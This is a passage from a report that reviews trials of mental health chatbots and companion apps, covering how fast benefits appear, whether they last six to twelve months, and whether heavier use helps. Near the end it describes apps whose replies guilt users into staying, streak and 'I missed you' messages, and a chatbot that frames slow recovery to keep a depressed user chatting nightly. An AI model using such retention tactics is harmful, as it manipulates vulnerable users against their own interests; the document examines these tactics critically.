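### How soon, and how much?

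People can feel measurably better within a few weeks of starting to use a chatbot. The 15 trials in Gong and colleagues' pool that lasted four weeks or less had an average effect of 0.49, or about 2.5 PHQ-9 points. In the Therabot trial, nearly all the advantage had appeared by week 4. These findings add to the case against telling Ruth to expect no change for months.

Some kinds of distress may ease even faster. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel and Schimpf (2026) randomly assigned 254 British and American adults to a single session with a chatbot or to surveys alone. The chatbot helped users reconsider their beliefs about the breakup. A week later, chatbot users were less distressed than the survey-only group, with an effect size of 0.70 among people who completed the survey. The difference was smaller after a month. Breakup distress differs from depression, and most people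 eventually recover from it without help, but the result fits the other evidence on single sessions.

The relief is often too small for an individual to notice. Kuta and colleagues cite 3.3 points on the PHQ-9 as the smallest difference that matters to patients. Therabot's advantage over the waitlist was slightly larger than that, but ChatMind, ChatGPT and the Israeli platform had smaller advantages.

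That threshold describes a change in one person, but the trials report averages, so comparing the two can be misleading. If a third of users improve by 8 points more than they otherwise would and the rest gain nothing, the average benefit is 2.7 points, below the threshold even though many people are much better. The same average could mean that everyone gained 2.7 points and hardly anyone noticed. Trials could distinguish these cases by also reporting how many people in each group responded or reached remission.

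Trials of two or three weeks can't show recovery because they end before anyone can tell whether an improvement lasts. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, covers symptoms over the previous two weeks. At the end of a two-week trial, it therefore covers the whole time since the person started using the app, and at the end of a three-week trial, it covers the second and third weeks.

Suppose Ruth joins a four-week trial and her depression score drops from 16 to 4. The researchers would count her as in remission. If she had a sudden gain in week 3 and lost half of it in week 6, they would never find out. They would also miss her recovery if she scored 14 at the end of the trial and got well over the next three months.

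If the waitlist group later catches up, the chatbot will have helped people recover sooner without making them more likely to recover. A month less of depression would still matter a great deal to the person who has it, but a company would have to describe the benefit as faster recovery.

Gong and colleagues found that only 11 of their 29 trials checked on people after the chatbot period had ended, and 5 of those stopped after one month. In the nine trials with usable depression results, the effect at the last check was 0.32, compared with 0.55 at the end of treatment in the larger pool. The two figures come from different sets of trials, so the drop doesn't prove that the benefit fades. Only one of the 29 trials followed people for as long as six months.

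## What remains after six or twelve months?

A chatbot's benefit can last for at least six months, even though most people stop using it within two. The evidence for this is one large randomised trial in Mexico. The two other long studies are harder to interpret, because one had no comparison group and the other mostly recruited mothers who weren't depressed.

### The Mindsurf trial

Mindsurf is a commercial app that teaches CBT through a chatbot, a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. In April and May 2025, Angelucci and colleagues advertised on Facebook and Instagram for Mexican women aged 18 to 50 who felt distressed. They excluded women with graduate education or household incomes above about $1,435 a month, because they wanted to study people who struggle to get care. Of the 1,964 women who joined, 983 got free access immediately and 981 had to wait six months.

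The women filled in the PHQ-8 after one, two and six months. The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts. Ruth answered 0 to that question, so she would score 16 on either version.

| | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average depression score of the waitlist group | 12.30 | 11.91 | 11.17 |
| How much lower women with access scored | 1.69 | 1.60 | 1.54 |
| Women with access who used the app that week | 56% | 36% | 10% |
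| Women who completed the survey | 95% | 94% | 82% |

The waitlist group improved by about a point between the first and last surveys, but after six months, women with access to the app still scored 1.54 points lower, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.0. If the app had only sped up a recovery that would have happened within those months anyway, the gap should have shrunk much more.

The benefit also began quickly. Each week the researchers sent a WhatsApp message asking the women to choose a happy, neutral or sad emoji. In the first week, women with access were already 10 percentage points more likely to choose the happy one. The difference peaked at around 20 points in weeks 4 to 6, then shrank but didn't disappear. Relief from stress faded more than relief from depression, falling by almost half between the second and sixth months.

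The average effect over the three surveys was 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing. The economists and mental health experts whom the researchers had asked to predict the result expected less than half of that.

For an individual woman, though, 1.5 points is a small change, less than half of the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest difference that matters to patients. Angelucci and colleagues call their result similar to Therabot's, which they give as 1.5 points, but Heinz and colleagues' published trial of Therabot found an effect of at least 3.5 points.

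Across the three surveys, 62% of the waitlist group's scores were 10 or higher, which suggests at least moderate depression, compared with 50% for women with access to Mindsurf. That is a worthwhile difference of about one woman in eight. But most women in both groups still had symptoms of depression. Only 16% of the scores from women with access were under 5, the usual cutoff for remission, compared with 9% on the waitlist.

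The trial has the usual weakness of a waitlist comparison. To check whether the women were answering to please the researchers, the team told a random subset what the study was testing. Those women didn't report larger benefits. Women on the waitlist were about as likely as the others to stop answering the surveys. All the women had signed a pledge to take part and received $15, which probably helped keep so many of them answering.

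### What happened when women kept the app for longer

Women who had access to Mindsurf for the full six months used it for an average of about four hours (242 minutes) in total, less than Therabot's users spent in eight weeks. More than a third of sessions started between nine at night and six in the morning, when Ruth would struggle to find a therapist.

A second experiment tested whether longer access helped. After three months, the researchers randomly chose half of the women with access to keep the full app for another three. The other half kept only the mood diary.

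| | Three months of access | Six months of access |
|---|---|---|
| Total use | 174 minutes | 242 minutes |
| Depression score at six months, compared with the waitlist | 1.69 points lower | 1.40 points lower |

Longer access increased use by 39% but didn't reduce depression further. The women who lost the full app after three months did better by 0.29 points, though that could easily be chance. The plausible range runs from 0.4 points in favour of longer access to 1.0 point in favour of shorter access.

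This is the best evidence against building a chatbot for months of use, but most women had lost interest by month three, so the longer access added only 68 minutes of use on average. Suppose one woman in five kept using the app and gained 2 points from it. The average for the whole group would improve by only 0.4 points, which the trial's results don't quite rule out. Keeping the app might therefore help a few committed users even if offering it to everyone for longer has no measurable effect on the average.

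The experiment also can't show how little use is enough, because everyone in it had already had three months of access. It offered more of the same app, and a chatbot with new material for month four, such as how to handle a setback, might do better, but a company would have to test that.

### Did new habits keep the benefit going?

Angelucci and colleagues think the benefit lasted because women learned habits early and kept them up without the app. At two and six months, women with access more often reported practising what Mindsurf recommends, such as breathing exercises, setting boundaries, writing about their feelings and keeping a sleep routine. Over the three surveys, they also slept about ten minutes longer a night and exercised slightly more often. Mental health tended to improve most among women whose sleep and behaviour improved most, but not among those who used the app most.

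The researchers estimated that better sleep and healthier behaviour accounted for between 34% and 48% of the benefit.

That estimate may be too high, because the sleep measure includes the PHQ-8's own question about sleep. If Ruth's depression lifted for any reason, she would probably sleep better, and both scores would improve together. She would probably exercise more too. Women who had used the app would also recognise its advice in the questions about recommended practices, and the researchers hadn't named this outcome in advance. Habits are still a plausible explanation, since CBT is meant to teach skills that people keep using, but the trial doesn't prove this.

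Therapy could have been another explanation, because the app made women more likely to see a therapist. At each survey, about 15% of women on the waitlist had seen one in the past month. Access to the app raised that share by 3 percentage points after one month, 5 after two and 8 after six. The increase was concentrated among women who started with moderate or severe distress. Only four women contacted a therapist through the app's referral service, so nearly all the women who saw a therapist must have found one elsewhere.

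The researchers estimate that therapy explained at most 5% of the app's benefit. They suggest the app eased some women's symptoms enough for them to arrange and attend appointments. If the therapy then worked, getting to those appointments could matter more to someone like Ruth than 1.5 points on a questionnaire.

### A year with Ash

People who started using Ash with at least moderate symptoms were much less depressed a year later, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much Ash contributed. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 299 American adults through ads on Meta's platforms for *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, which they have since updated with data up to September 2026. Everyone scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or on a similar questionnaire for anxiety.

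| | Start | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 299 | 217 | 159 | 197 | 185 |
| Average PHQ-9 score | 15.45 | 10.78 | 10.21 | 9.78 | 9.41 |
| Effect size compared with the start | | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The average fell by 6 points over the year, and more than three quarters of that drop came in the first six weeks. The effect size of 0.98 isn't directly comparable with Mindsurf's 0.29, because Mindsurf's figure compares people who had the app with people who didn't, whereas this one compares Ash's users with themselves at the start. It therefore includes natural remission, regression to the mean and the effects of any other help they were getting. About 24% were also in therapy, and 37% were taking psychiatric medication.

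The waitlist group in the Therabot trial gives a rough idea of how much Ash's users might have improved without a chatbot. That group, also recruited through Meta ads, improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks, while Ash's users improved by 4.7 points in six. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that much of the improvement could have happened without Ash.

Hull and colleagues acknowledge that spontaneous remission or placebo effects may explain some of the change. They argue that these don't explain all of it, partly because only 12.5% of people with untreated depression remit on their own. That figure comes from waitlists lasting 4 to 12 weeks. Whiteford and colleagues estimated that 53% of untreated adults in primary care reach remission within a year. Remission rates also can't be compared directly with a drop in average scores, because they measure how many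 people got well.

### Who joined the Ash study, and who stopped answering

The researchers reviewed 1,808 user records and kept 299. They removed 563 as possibly fraudulent and 546 that didn't meet the clinical criteria. Another 344 people declined to take part, and 56 had technical problems. People with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe addiction couldn't join, so the results don't apply to them.

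Two of the rules could have made Ash look better. Everyone in the sample had to complete at least one follow-up survey, which leaves out anyone who tried Ash once, found it useless and never came back. The researchers also treated a blank answer or "idk" to the question about goals as a sign of fraud. Many of these accounts were probably fake, but someone too depressed to name a goal might answer the same way.

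At twelve months, 114 of the 299 people didn't fill in the PHQ-9. Hull and colleagues checked whether people who missed surveys differed in age, gender, income, treatment or earlier symptoms, and found no clear differences. That is reassuring about how they were doing when last surveyed, but it doesn't show how they were doing later. On the pessimistic assumption that all 114 were back at the starting average of 15.45, the whole sample would average about 11.7, an improvement of 3.7 points instead of 6.

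All five researchers have ties to Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Three are current or former employees, a fourth holds advisor shares, and the fifth, Matteo Malgaroli of New York University, received a research grant from the company. Malgaroli did the formal analysis, while company employees helped design the methods, prepare the data and write the paper. The figures may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the study with a control group before anyone relies on them.

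### How can most users be non-responders?

The same paper sorts the participants into three groups. The largest group, 171 people (57.2%), didn't respond, while 111 (37.1%) were improving and 17 (5.7%) improved rapidly. This is consistent with the large average improvement, since an average can hide very different results.

Suppose 100 people all start at 15. Fifty-seven improve by 2 points, 37 by 11 and 6 by 14. The average improvement is about 6 points, the same as in the Ash study, although more than half of the people hardly changed.

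"Non-responder" also has an unusual meaning here. Elsewhere, a patient responds when her depression score falls by at least half. Hull and colleagues instead used a statistical model to group people whose scores for depression, anxiety, social support and activity in daily life, taken together, followed similar curves. Someone whose depression improved a lot could still fit the non-responding group best if the other three scores barely changed.

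The two results also cover different people. The average at twelve months includes only the 185 who answered, while the model assigned all 299 to a group and allowed for the possibility that people skip surveys because they aren't getting better. That is a sensible precaution, but the researchers also tried several models with different numbers of groups, and other reasonable choices would have given different percentages.

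People who later improved had already rated their working alliance with Ash more highly after two weeks. A good alliance may have helped them, or they may have already been feeling better and given Ash the credit.

In the two improving groups, people's depression fell more in fortnights when they used Ash more, but among non-responders, heavier use went with less improvement. This doesn't show that Ash harmed them, since people may talk to a chatbot more when they feel worse. But if Ruth is messaging Ash every night, the company can't assume that she is getting better.

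Most people used Ash much less after the first six weeks. They sent a median of about 51 messages a week during those six weeks and 1.5 a week from then until six months. In the second half of the year, only 35% used it at all.

### A chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers

In the third study, a chatbot called Rosie made no clear difference to mothers' depression or anxiety after a year. Norell and colleagues published the trial in *JAMA Network Open*, and Gallagher (2026) describes it in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*. The researchers recruited 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got Rosie, and the other half got a children's book every month from a book club. The participants' average age was 32.6, and half already had their baby when they joined (Yesil,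 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*).

At twelve months, Rosie's users scored 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 than the book club, with a plausible range from 1.05 points lower to 0.59 higher. Their anxiety scores were 0.10 points higher, and both differences could be due to chance. Rosie had no clear effect on emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, contraception or sleep.

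Of the mothers given Rosie, 98.4% asked it at least one question, so the result can't be explained by mothers never trying it. But the researchers paid them 50 cents a question, up to $45, so it's hard to know how much they would have used Rosie without the payments.

A better explanation is that most of the mothers weren't depressed to begin with. Their median PHQ-9 score was 3, so at least half were below the cutoff for remission and could improve by at most 3 points. Ruth, who scored 16, has far more room to improve. The trial shows that giving this chatbot to mothers in general doesn't noticeably improve their mood, but it can't show whether a chatbot would help those who are depressed.

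Rosie also wasn't designed to treat depression, though its answers to questions such as how often a newborn should feed might spare a mother some worry. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, a report on an earlier pilot, describes an app that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. Quynh Nguyen, one of the researchers behind Rosie, says in the University of Maryland's *pocket sized support for new parents* that the aim was to make health information accessible to everyone.

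The book club may have helped too, since mothers in it could contact the study's staff and reading to a baby can be enjoyable. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a three-month pilot, suggests that the same kind of club offered support and time with the child. Rosie's users became less anxious and stressed in that pilot, but the difference from the book club wasn't statistically significant.

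Two results from the year-long trial are reasons for caution. Mothers who used Rosie more had higher anxiety scores, though anxious mothers may ask more questions. Among those who were pregnant when they joined, Rosie's users reported 40% more pregnancy complications at twelve months. The researchers suggest that Rosie may have made them more aware of symptoms, or that the result is due to chance, since the difference didn't appear when they analysed all the surveys together.

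### What this means for a product planned around months of use

The three studies asked different questions, so their results don't contradict each other.

| | Mindsurf | Ash | Rosie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,964 distressed Mexican women | 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety | 400 pregnant women and new mothers, mostly with few symptoms |
| Comparison | Six-month waitlist | None | Monthly children's books |
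| Last survey | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Depression at the last survey | 1.5 points lower than the waitlist group | 6 points lower than at the start | No clear difference from the book club |

Mindsurf should count most, because it had a large randomised sample of distressed people. Ash's results are compatible with a benefit of about the same size, a larger one, or none.

A company planning a six-month programme should expect most people to miss most of it. Only 36% of the women with access to Mindsurf used it in week 8. Ruth will probably never see her app's best lesson if it comes in the third month.

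Tracking people for months is much more realistic than talking to them for months. In week 26 of the Mindsurf trial, 75% of the women still answered the weekly message about their mood, although only 10% of those with access to the app were using it. Answering took a second, since they only had to tap an emoji. The women had also promised to take part, so ordinary users would probably answer less often. Still, an app could send Ruth a short questionnaire after six months, whether or not she has opened the app since the spring.

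Half of the scores from women with access to Mindsurf still suggested at least moderate depression, and most of Ash's users were in the non-responding group. Many people will still be depressed after they stop using a chatbot, so it is reasonable for the chatbot to tell them that recovery can take months. But it would mislead them if it implied that they need to spend those months using it, because some would do better to spend them in therapy.

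None of the three studies shows how many people got well and stayed well. An average that holds steady from one month to six could mean that the same women stayed better, or that some relapsed while others recovered. To tell which happened, researchers would have to track each person's scores and report how many relapsed.

Preventing relapse may be a better reason for a companion to stay in touch with users for months than treating the original episode. Live Well News' *Online mindfulness course lowered depression relapse in 500 pregnant women* (2026) reports on a trial among women who had been depressed more than once. By six months after birth, 33% of those offered the course had relapsed, compared with 44% of the others, even though its effect on symptoms had faded after it ended. The course wasn't a chatbot, and the women's risk of relapse was unusually high. But a company could test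 this by randomly giving some recovered users a few check-ins over the following year and counting how many in each group become depressed again.

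## Does more time with a chatbot bring more recovery?

There is little evidence that more time with a chatbot brings more recovery. In some studies heavier users improve slightly more than other people, and in others they end up lonelier, but most of these studies let people choose how much to use the chatbot, so the amount of use may not have caused the difference. This matters for companions built around slow recovery because a company that tells a user to expect months of depression can easily leave them thinking they need months of chatting.

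### Is use a dose?

Howard's group could count therapy sessions as doses because one session is much like another. Van Swearingen and colleagues tried four measures of Ash use: days of use, sessions, total minutes and messages sent. They studied 1,284 people who started using Ash in the first half of 2026 and answered questions in the app at the start and four weeks later. People rated their life satisfaction, relationships and sleep, and said on how many days of the past week they had left home, but none of the questions measured depression.

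All four answers improved a little on average. Life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10, and days out rose from 4.83 to 5.10. The study had no comparison group, so natural recovery could explain some or all of the improvement.

People who used Ash on more days, in more sessions or for more minutes had slightly better results. Each measure explained about 1% of the differences at week 4 that remained after adjusting for starting scores. Someone who used Ash on 20 days instead of 10 would score about 0.27 points higher on life satisfaction, and someone who spent twice as many minutes would score about 0.13 points higher.

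The number of messages didn't clearly predict any of the four answers. The researchers conclude that regular use may matter more than long conversations, and that apps should encourage people to come back. Their results support this only weakly, because total minutes, which also reflect how long people talk, predicted the answers nearly as well as days did. People who sent more messages had slightly better scores, though chance could explain the difference. The researchers tested each measure separately, so they can't tell whether extra days help people who spend the same number of minutes.

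All four measures were better at predicting whether people felt they were working with Ash towards shared goals. Regular users may therefore feel close to a chatbot without being much better off.

In *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026), the same research group looked for typical patterns of use among far more people. Van Swearingen and colleagues report that both intensive users and people who used Ash in short bursts improved. If both patterns are associated with improvement, a company has no good reason to push people who use it in short bursts to use it more intensively.

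### Why heavy users can look healthier

Even the 1% may not be caused by using Ash. The researchers counted use over the same four weeks in which people's lives improved, so they can't tell which came first. Suppose Ruth starts sleeping better in week 2 because a noisy neighbour has moved out. She has more energy, opens the app more often and reports a better month. The neighbour's move caused both her extra use and her improvement.

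More time with a chatbot can also go with less recovery if people talk to it more when they feel worse, as the non-responders in the year-long Ash study may have done. If both patterns occur, a study of all users might find a weak link between use and recovery, or none, whatever the chatbot's real effect.

Selection is another problem, because only people who opened the app in week 4 could answer the second questionnaire. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot lightly and 100 use it heavily, and half of each group improves regardless of how much they use it. All the heavy users answer, but 30 light users who felt better have stopped opening the app. The researchers will find that 50% of the heavy users improved but only 20 of the remaining 70 light users (29%), so the chatbot will seem to work better the more people use it. If the missing 30 instead left because they weren't improving, 50 of the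 remaining 70 light users (71%) will have improved, and heavy use will look harmful.

The people who answered were unusually heavy users. Their median use was 2,341 minutes, or 39 hours, in four weeks, compared with about 20 hours in a random sample of 1,000 Ash users. Even that sample included only people who were still using Ash in the fourth week. Women with six months of access to Mindsurf benefited from using it for an average of only about four hours in total. The two studies measured different things, so we can't conclude from them that Mindsurf works better per hour. But an app can evidently help with far less than 39 hours of use.

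Some of the 39 hours probably wasn't conversation. The median number of messages was 510, or roughly one every four and a half minutes. The researchers counted at most two hours per session, in case people had left the app open, but that could still include a lot of idle time.

If the 39 hours are roughly right, they come to 84 minutes a day, which Ruth would have to take from something else. If she would otherwise have lain awake worrying, she might lose nothing. If she would have gone for a walk or seen her sister, the chatbot would have to do her more good than those to leave her better off. A study that only counts minutes in the app can't show whether it does.

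### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

People can want something more while enjoying it less. Psychologists who study addiction call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the drive to repeat it "wanting". Kirk and colleagues used this distinction in a four-week experiment with chatbots that varied in how much they sought a relationship with the user. To measure liking, they asked participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. To measure wanting, they asked every Friday how sad participants felt that the week's conversations had ended.

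The relationship-seeking versions lost most of their early advantage because people gradually tired of them and grew to like the more distant versions. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the distant ones.

People who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and their sadness grew faster over the month. Most of the growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so the approaching end of the study explains part of it. People also felt less and less understood by the chatbot, whichever version they had.

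Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern may be an early sign of dependence, but it is not a diagnosis. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more will show the pattern. If the conversations are also about emotional matters instead of politics, they estimate one more for every 11. Another 14% of participants came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more.

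At the end, people could choose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. They had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who simply left.

After four weeks, people who used the relationship-seeking and distant versions had the same emotional health on average. The plausible range for the difference was only 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial rules out all but a trivial difference. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is strong evidence that a warmer chatbot doesn't improve the public's mental health within a month.

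The evidence on the amount of use is weaker. Kirk and colleagues compared the people who chatted for a month with 1,506 others who had a single session. People who talked about emotional and personal topics for a month were no better off than those who had one session, while people who talked about politics for a month had slightly better emotional health. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to a month or a single session, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

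The chatbot also wasn't designed for therapy. Someone with Ruth's score of 16 might gain more from a month of conversations than the general public would, particularly if she learned something from them.

The experiment does expose a problem with how companies train their models. Companies often reward replies that people prefer in a single conversation, which is when relationship-seeking appeals most. The moderately relationship-seeking version was the most engaging and made people most attached. Typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to it.

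### Following advice without feeling better

A chatbot can change what people do without making them feel better. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. They randomly assigned most participants to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group to talk about hobbies and interests.

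Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the control group, who had received advice about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group right after the conversation, but by the follow-up the two groups' wellbeing no longer clearly differed.

Both groups in Luettgau and colleagues' trial talked to the same chatbot, so it tests only whether discussing a problem helps more than a pleasant chat. It doesn't show that the advice was useless. Menzel and Schimpf found that a single session on breakups reduced distress, but they compared it with surveys alone and recruited people who were already upset. Luettgau and colleagues' participants were a cross-section of the public, and many brought up fairly minor problems.

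People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't. But the difference was just as large in the hobby group, and people who act on advice may already have been more motivated or hopeful. The same problem arises when a company reports that users who complete its exercises improve most.

The trial suggests that a chatbot should ask Ruth what happened after she followed its advice. If it advised her to call a friend and she did, the company might count that as a success, but the call could have gone badly.

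### Heavier use and loneliness

Loneliness is worth measuring alongside depression because a chatbot could relieve low mood for an evening while replacing time with other people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent the most time with it ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores on each measure.

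The differences were small, and people chose how long to talk. For example, someone whose friends were away that month might have felt lonelier and used ChatGPT more. People talked for about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user for 28 minutes, a third of the daily figure for Ash, so we can learn little from the study about people who use a chatbot for an hour or more a day.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the topic of conversation and whether people typed or spoke. In one version of their paper, people who used voice were less lonely than those who typed for the same length of time. Another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of anything they assigned. The first result is therefore too uncertain to design a product around.

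The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed people for much longer in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*. They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who had increased their social use of chatbots also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey.

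Because these surveys were months apart, they give a better idea of what came first than Fang and colleagues' study does, but they still can't establish cause. If Ruth slowly became depressed over a year, she might turn to a chatbot in spring and withdraw from her friends by summer without the chatbot having any effect on her. The result also relies on a single question about isolation, and use didn't predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people took part but only 979 completed all four surveys.

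The effect may also depend on who else a person can talk to. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companion apps. These people are the most likely to be lonely already, so here too the lower wellbeing could come from loneliness rather than from the apps.

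Results from a randomized trial are less alarming. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The two groups didn't clearly differ in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. The results don't support the idea that three weeks with a companion app makes most people more or less lonely. However, the analysis included only the 155 people who finished, so it could have missed a small benefit or harm.

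Talking to another person may help more than talking to a chatbot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment that randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. Dunn, who worked on the study, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are fine if you are starving but no substitute for proper food.

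The most worrying result about depression itself is also the least reliable. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked 102 experienced users of role-play companions to talk to a character for a week and then stop for a week. Depression scores fell during the first week among people who started with higher scores. Scores rose again during the second week in a group with mild distress.

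That group had only ten people. The reported statistics are also inconsistent. The test result for the rise would normally mean a p-value of about 0.29, but the paper gives 0.040. Without a comparison group, the fall could be regression to the mean and the rise ordinary fluctuation. These people may have missed their companion, but it would take a much larger trial to show it.

The table separates what researchers assigned at random in these studies from what they didn't.

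| | Assigned at random | Not assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Van Swearingen and colleagues | Nothing | Days, sessions, minutes and messages |
| Kirk and colleagues | How relationship-seeking the chatbot was, the topic, and whether it remembered earlier chats | A month of use or a single session |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Discussing a problem or a hobby | Whether people followed the advice |
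| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and the topic | Time spent |
| Folk and Dunn | Nothing | How often people used chatbots socially |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Whether people carried on afterwards |
| Deng and colleagues | Nothing | Which character people chose and how they talked to it |

None of these studies recruited people because they were depressed, and Deng and colleagues excluded anyone with a serious mental health condition. None of them randomly gave some people more time with a chatbot than others. The Mindsurf experiment came closest to doing this with distressed people. It randomly extended some women's access, and the extra use brought no further benefit.

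A direct test would be fairly simple. A company could recruit people with PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more and randomly invite half to return every evening and half once a week, with the same lessons for both. If more contact helps, the group invited every evening should be less depressed after three months, with people who dropped out included in the comparison.

### What keeps people talking

Most people stop using mental health apps quickly, so companies have a strong reason to look for ways to keep them. Amit Baumel and colleagues reported in 2019 that only about 3% of people who installed a typical popular mental health app were still opening it a month later. Studies usually keep more people because they pay them or choose committed users, though most people in the year-long Ash study had also stopped by the second half of the year.

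Companion apps aren't necessarily harder to stop using than other apps. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's study ended, 14 of the 65 people from the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey (22%) had kept using it. In the word-game group, 40 of 65 (62%) had kept playing. Both products had game-like features, rewards for taking part and adverts for subscriptions. But the participants hadn't sought out a companion, and someone who downloads Replika because she is lonely may find it harder to stop using.

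A chatbot's voice can also affect how long people use it. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, people who typed spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with ChatGPT. Those who spoke to a version with an expressive, emotionally engaging voice spent 6.16 minutes, or 42% more. The researchers assigned the voice at random, so the voice probably caused the extra use, but they found no dependable benefit to go with it.

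Some companion apps also try to stop people leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined replies to 1,200 goodbye messages on six popular apps. About four in ten replies put emotional pressure on users to stay, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people talking for longer, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The wellness app Flourish never replied this way, so companies can choose not to.

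A farewell like that would raise several of the figures Van Swearingen and colleagues treat as engagement. If Ruth tries to leave at eleven and the app keeps her for another 30 minutes, her time in the app and her message count both go up. Her usage record alone wouldn't show whether she was learning to question a harsh thought or trying to get to bed.

Developers of purpose-built chatbots say they aim for something better than this. Van Swearingen and colleagues write that such models "can be optimized for off-platform functioning", meaning how well people live when they aren't using the app. They consider engagement the usual main target for general-purpose models. Improving life outside the app is a good aim, and measuring how often people leave home is a sensible start. But the same paper recommends encouraging people to return consistently, based on a 1% association. A company that rewarded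 its model for both could easily end up favoring return visits, because it can count those every day but must ask people about the rest of their lives.

### Use that leads somewhere

Some chatbot use supports a step in treatment, while some only prolongs contact. If Ruth spends ten minutes planning a walk, the purpose is to get her out walking, and she needs the chatbot again only to plan the next walk or work out why she didn't go. If she spends an hour each night describing the same bad day, she may feel heard, but nothing in the conversation gives her a reason to stop.

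Practising a difficult conversation is one useful way to spend time with a chatbot. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment by Dunn's team, in which people thought of a hard conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used the AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the real conversation. The researchers could judge this use by what people did afterwards, regardless of how long they had spent with the AI.

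Frequent contact can also be useful. Therabot's daily prompts stopped after 30 days, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. Such prompts may help someone build a habit, and the fixed end date keeps them from becoming permanent. The trial didn't test whether fewer prompts would have worked as well.

A message about slow recovery can serve either kind of use. Suppose two companies both tell Ruth, truthfully, that recovery can take months.

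| | Serves a treatment step | Only extends contact |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth says she isn't getting better fast enough | Recovery can take months, so let's choose one thing for this week. Could you ring your sister on Saturday? | Recovery can take months, so come and talk to me every night |
| She says goodnight | Goodnight, and I hope Saturday goes well | Wait, I noticed something about you today |
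| She stays away for three days | No message until Sunday, as they agreed | You've lost your streak, and I've missed you |
| She scores under 5 twice, two weeks apart | You could stop here, and I'll send one questionnaire in three months | The hardest part of recovery is still ahead |

In the first row, the two replies begin with the same words. The first company uses them to explain why Ruth should try something small now without expecting it to cure her. The second uses them to make nightly conversations sound like part of the treatment, although no trial has shown that depressed people need nightly conversations. A regulator or researcher who checked only whether each app gave honest information about recovery would pass both.

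The goodnight reply in the second column works by making Ruth curious, like some of the farewells De Freitas and colleagues found. The other reply lets her go to bed and reminds her of the plan.

If Ruth doesn't open the app for three days, she may be doing what she planned, though the company may find this hard to accept because it looks like losing a user. If she agreed to a message on Sunday, the app can ask then whether she rang her sister and how it went. A streak would reward her for opening the app on Friday even if she had nothing to say, and a message saying the app had missed her might make her feel guilty about a few good days.

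The slow-recovery message could do the most harm in the last row. Ruth has met the usual standard for remission twice, yet the second company tells her that she is still near the beginning. She might relapse later, which is a good reason to send her a questionnaire in three months, but not to keep her talking every night until then.

The second company can use the same message when Ruth isn't improving. It can tell her after two months without progress that it's still early, and tell her the same thing after four. Unless the company has told her in advance how long is too long, no result could show her that the chatbot isn't working.

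## How can progress be measured over months?

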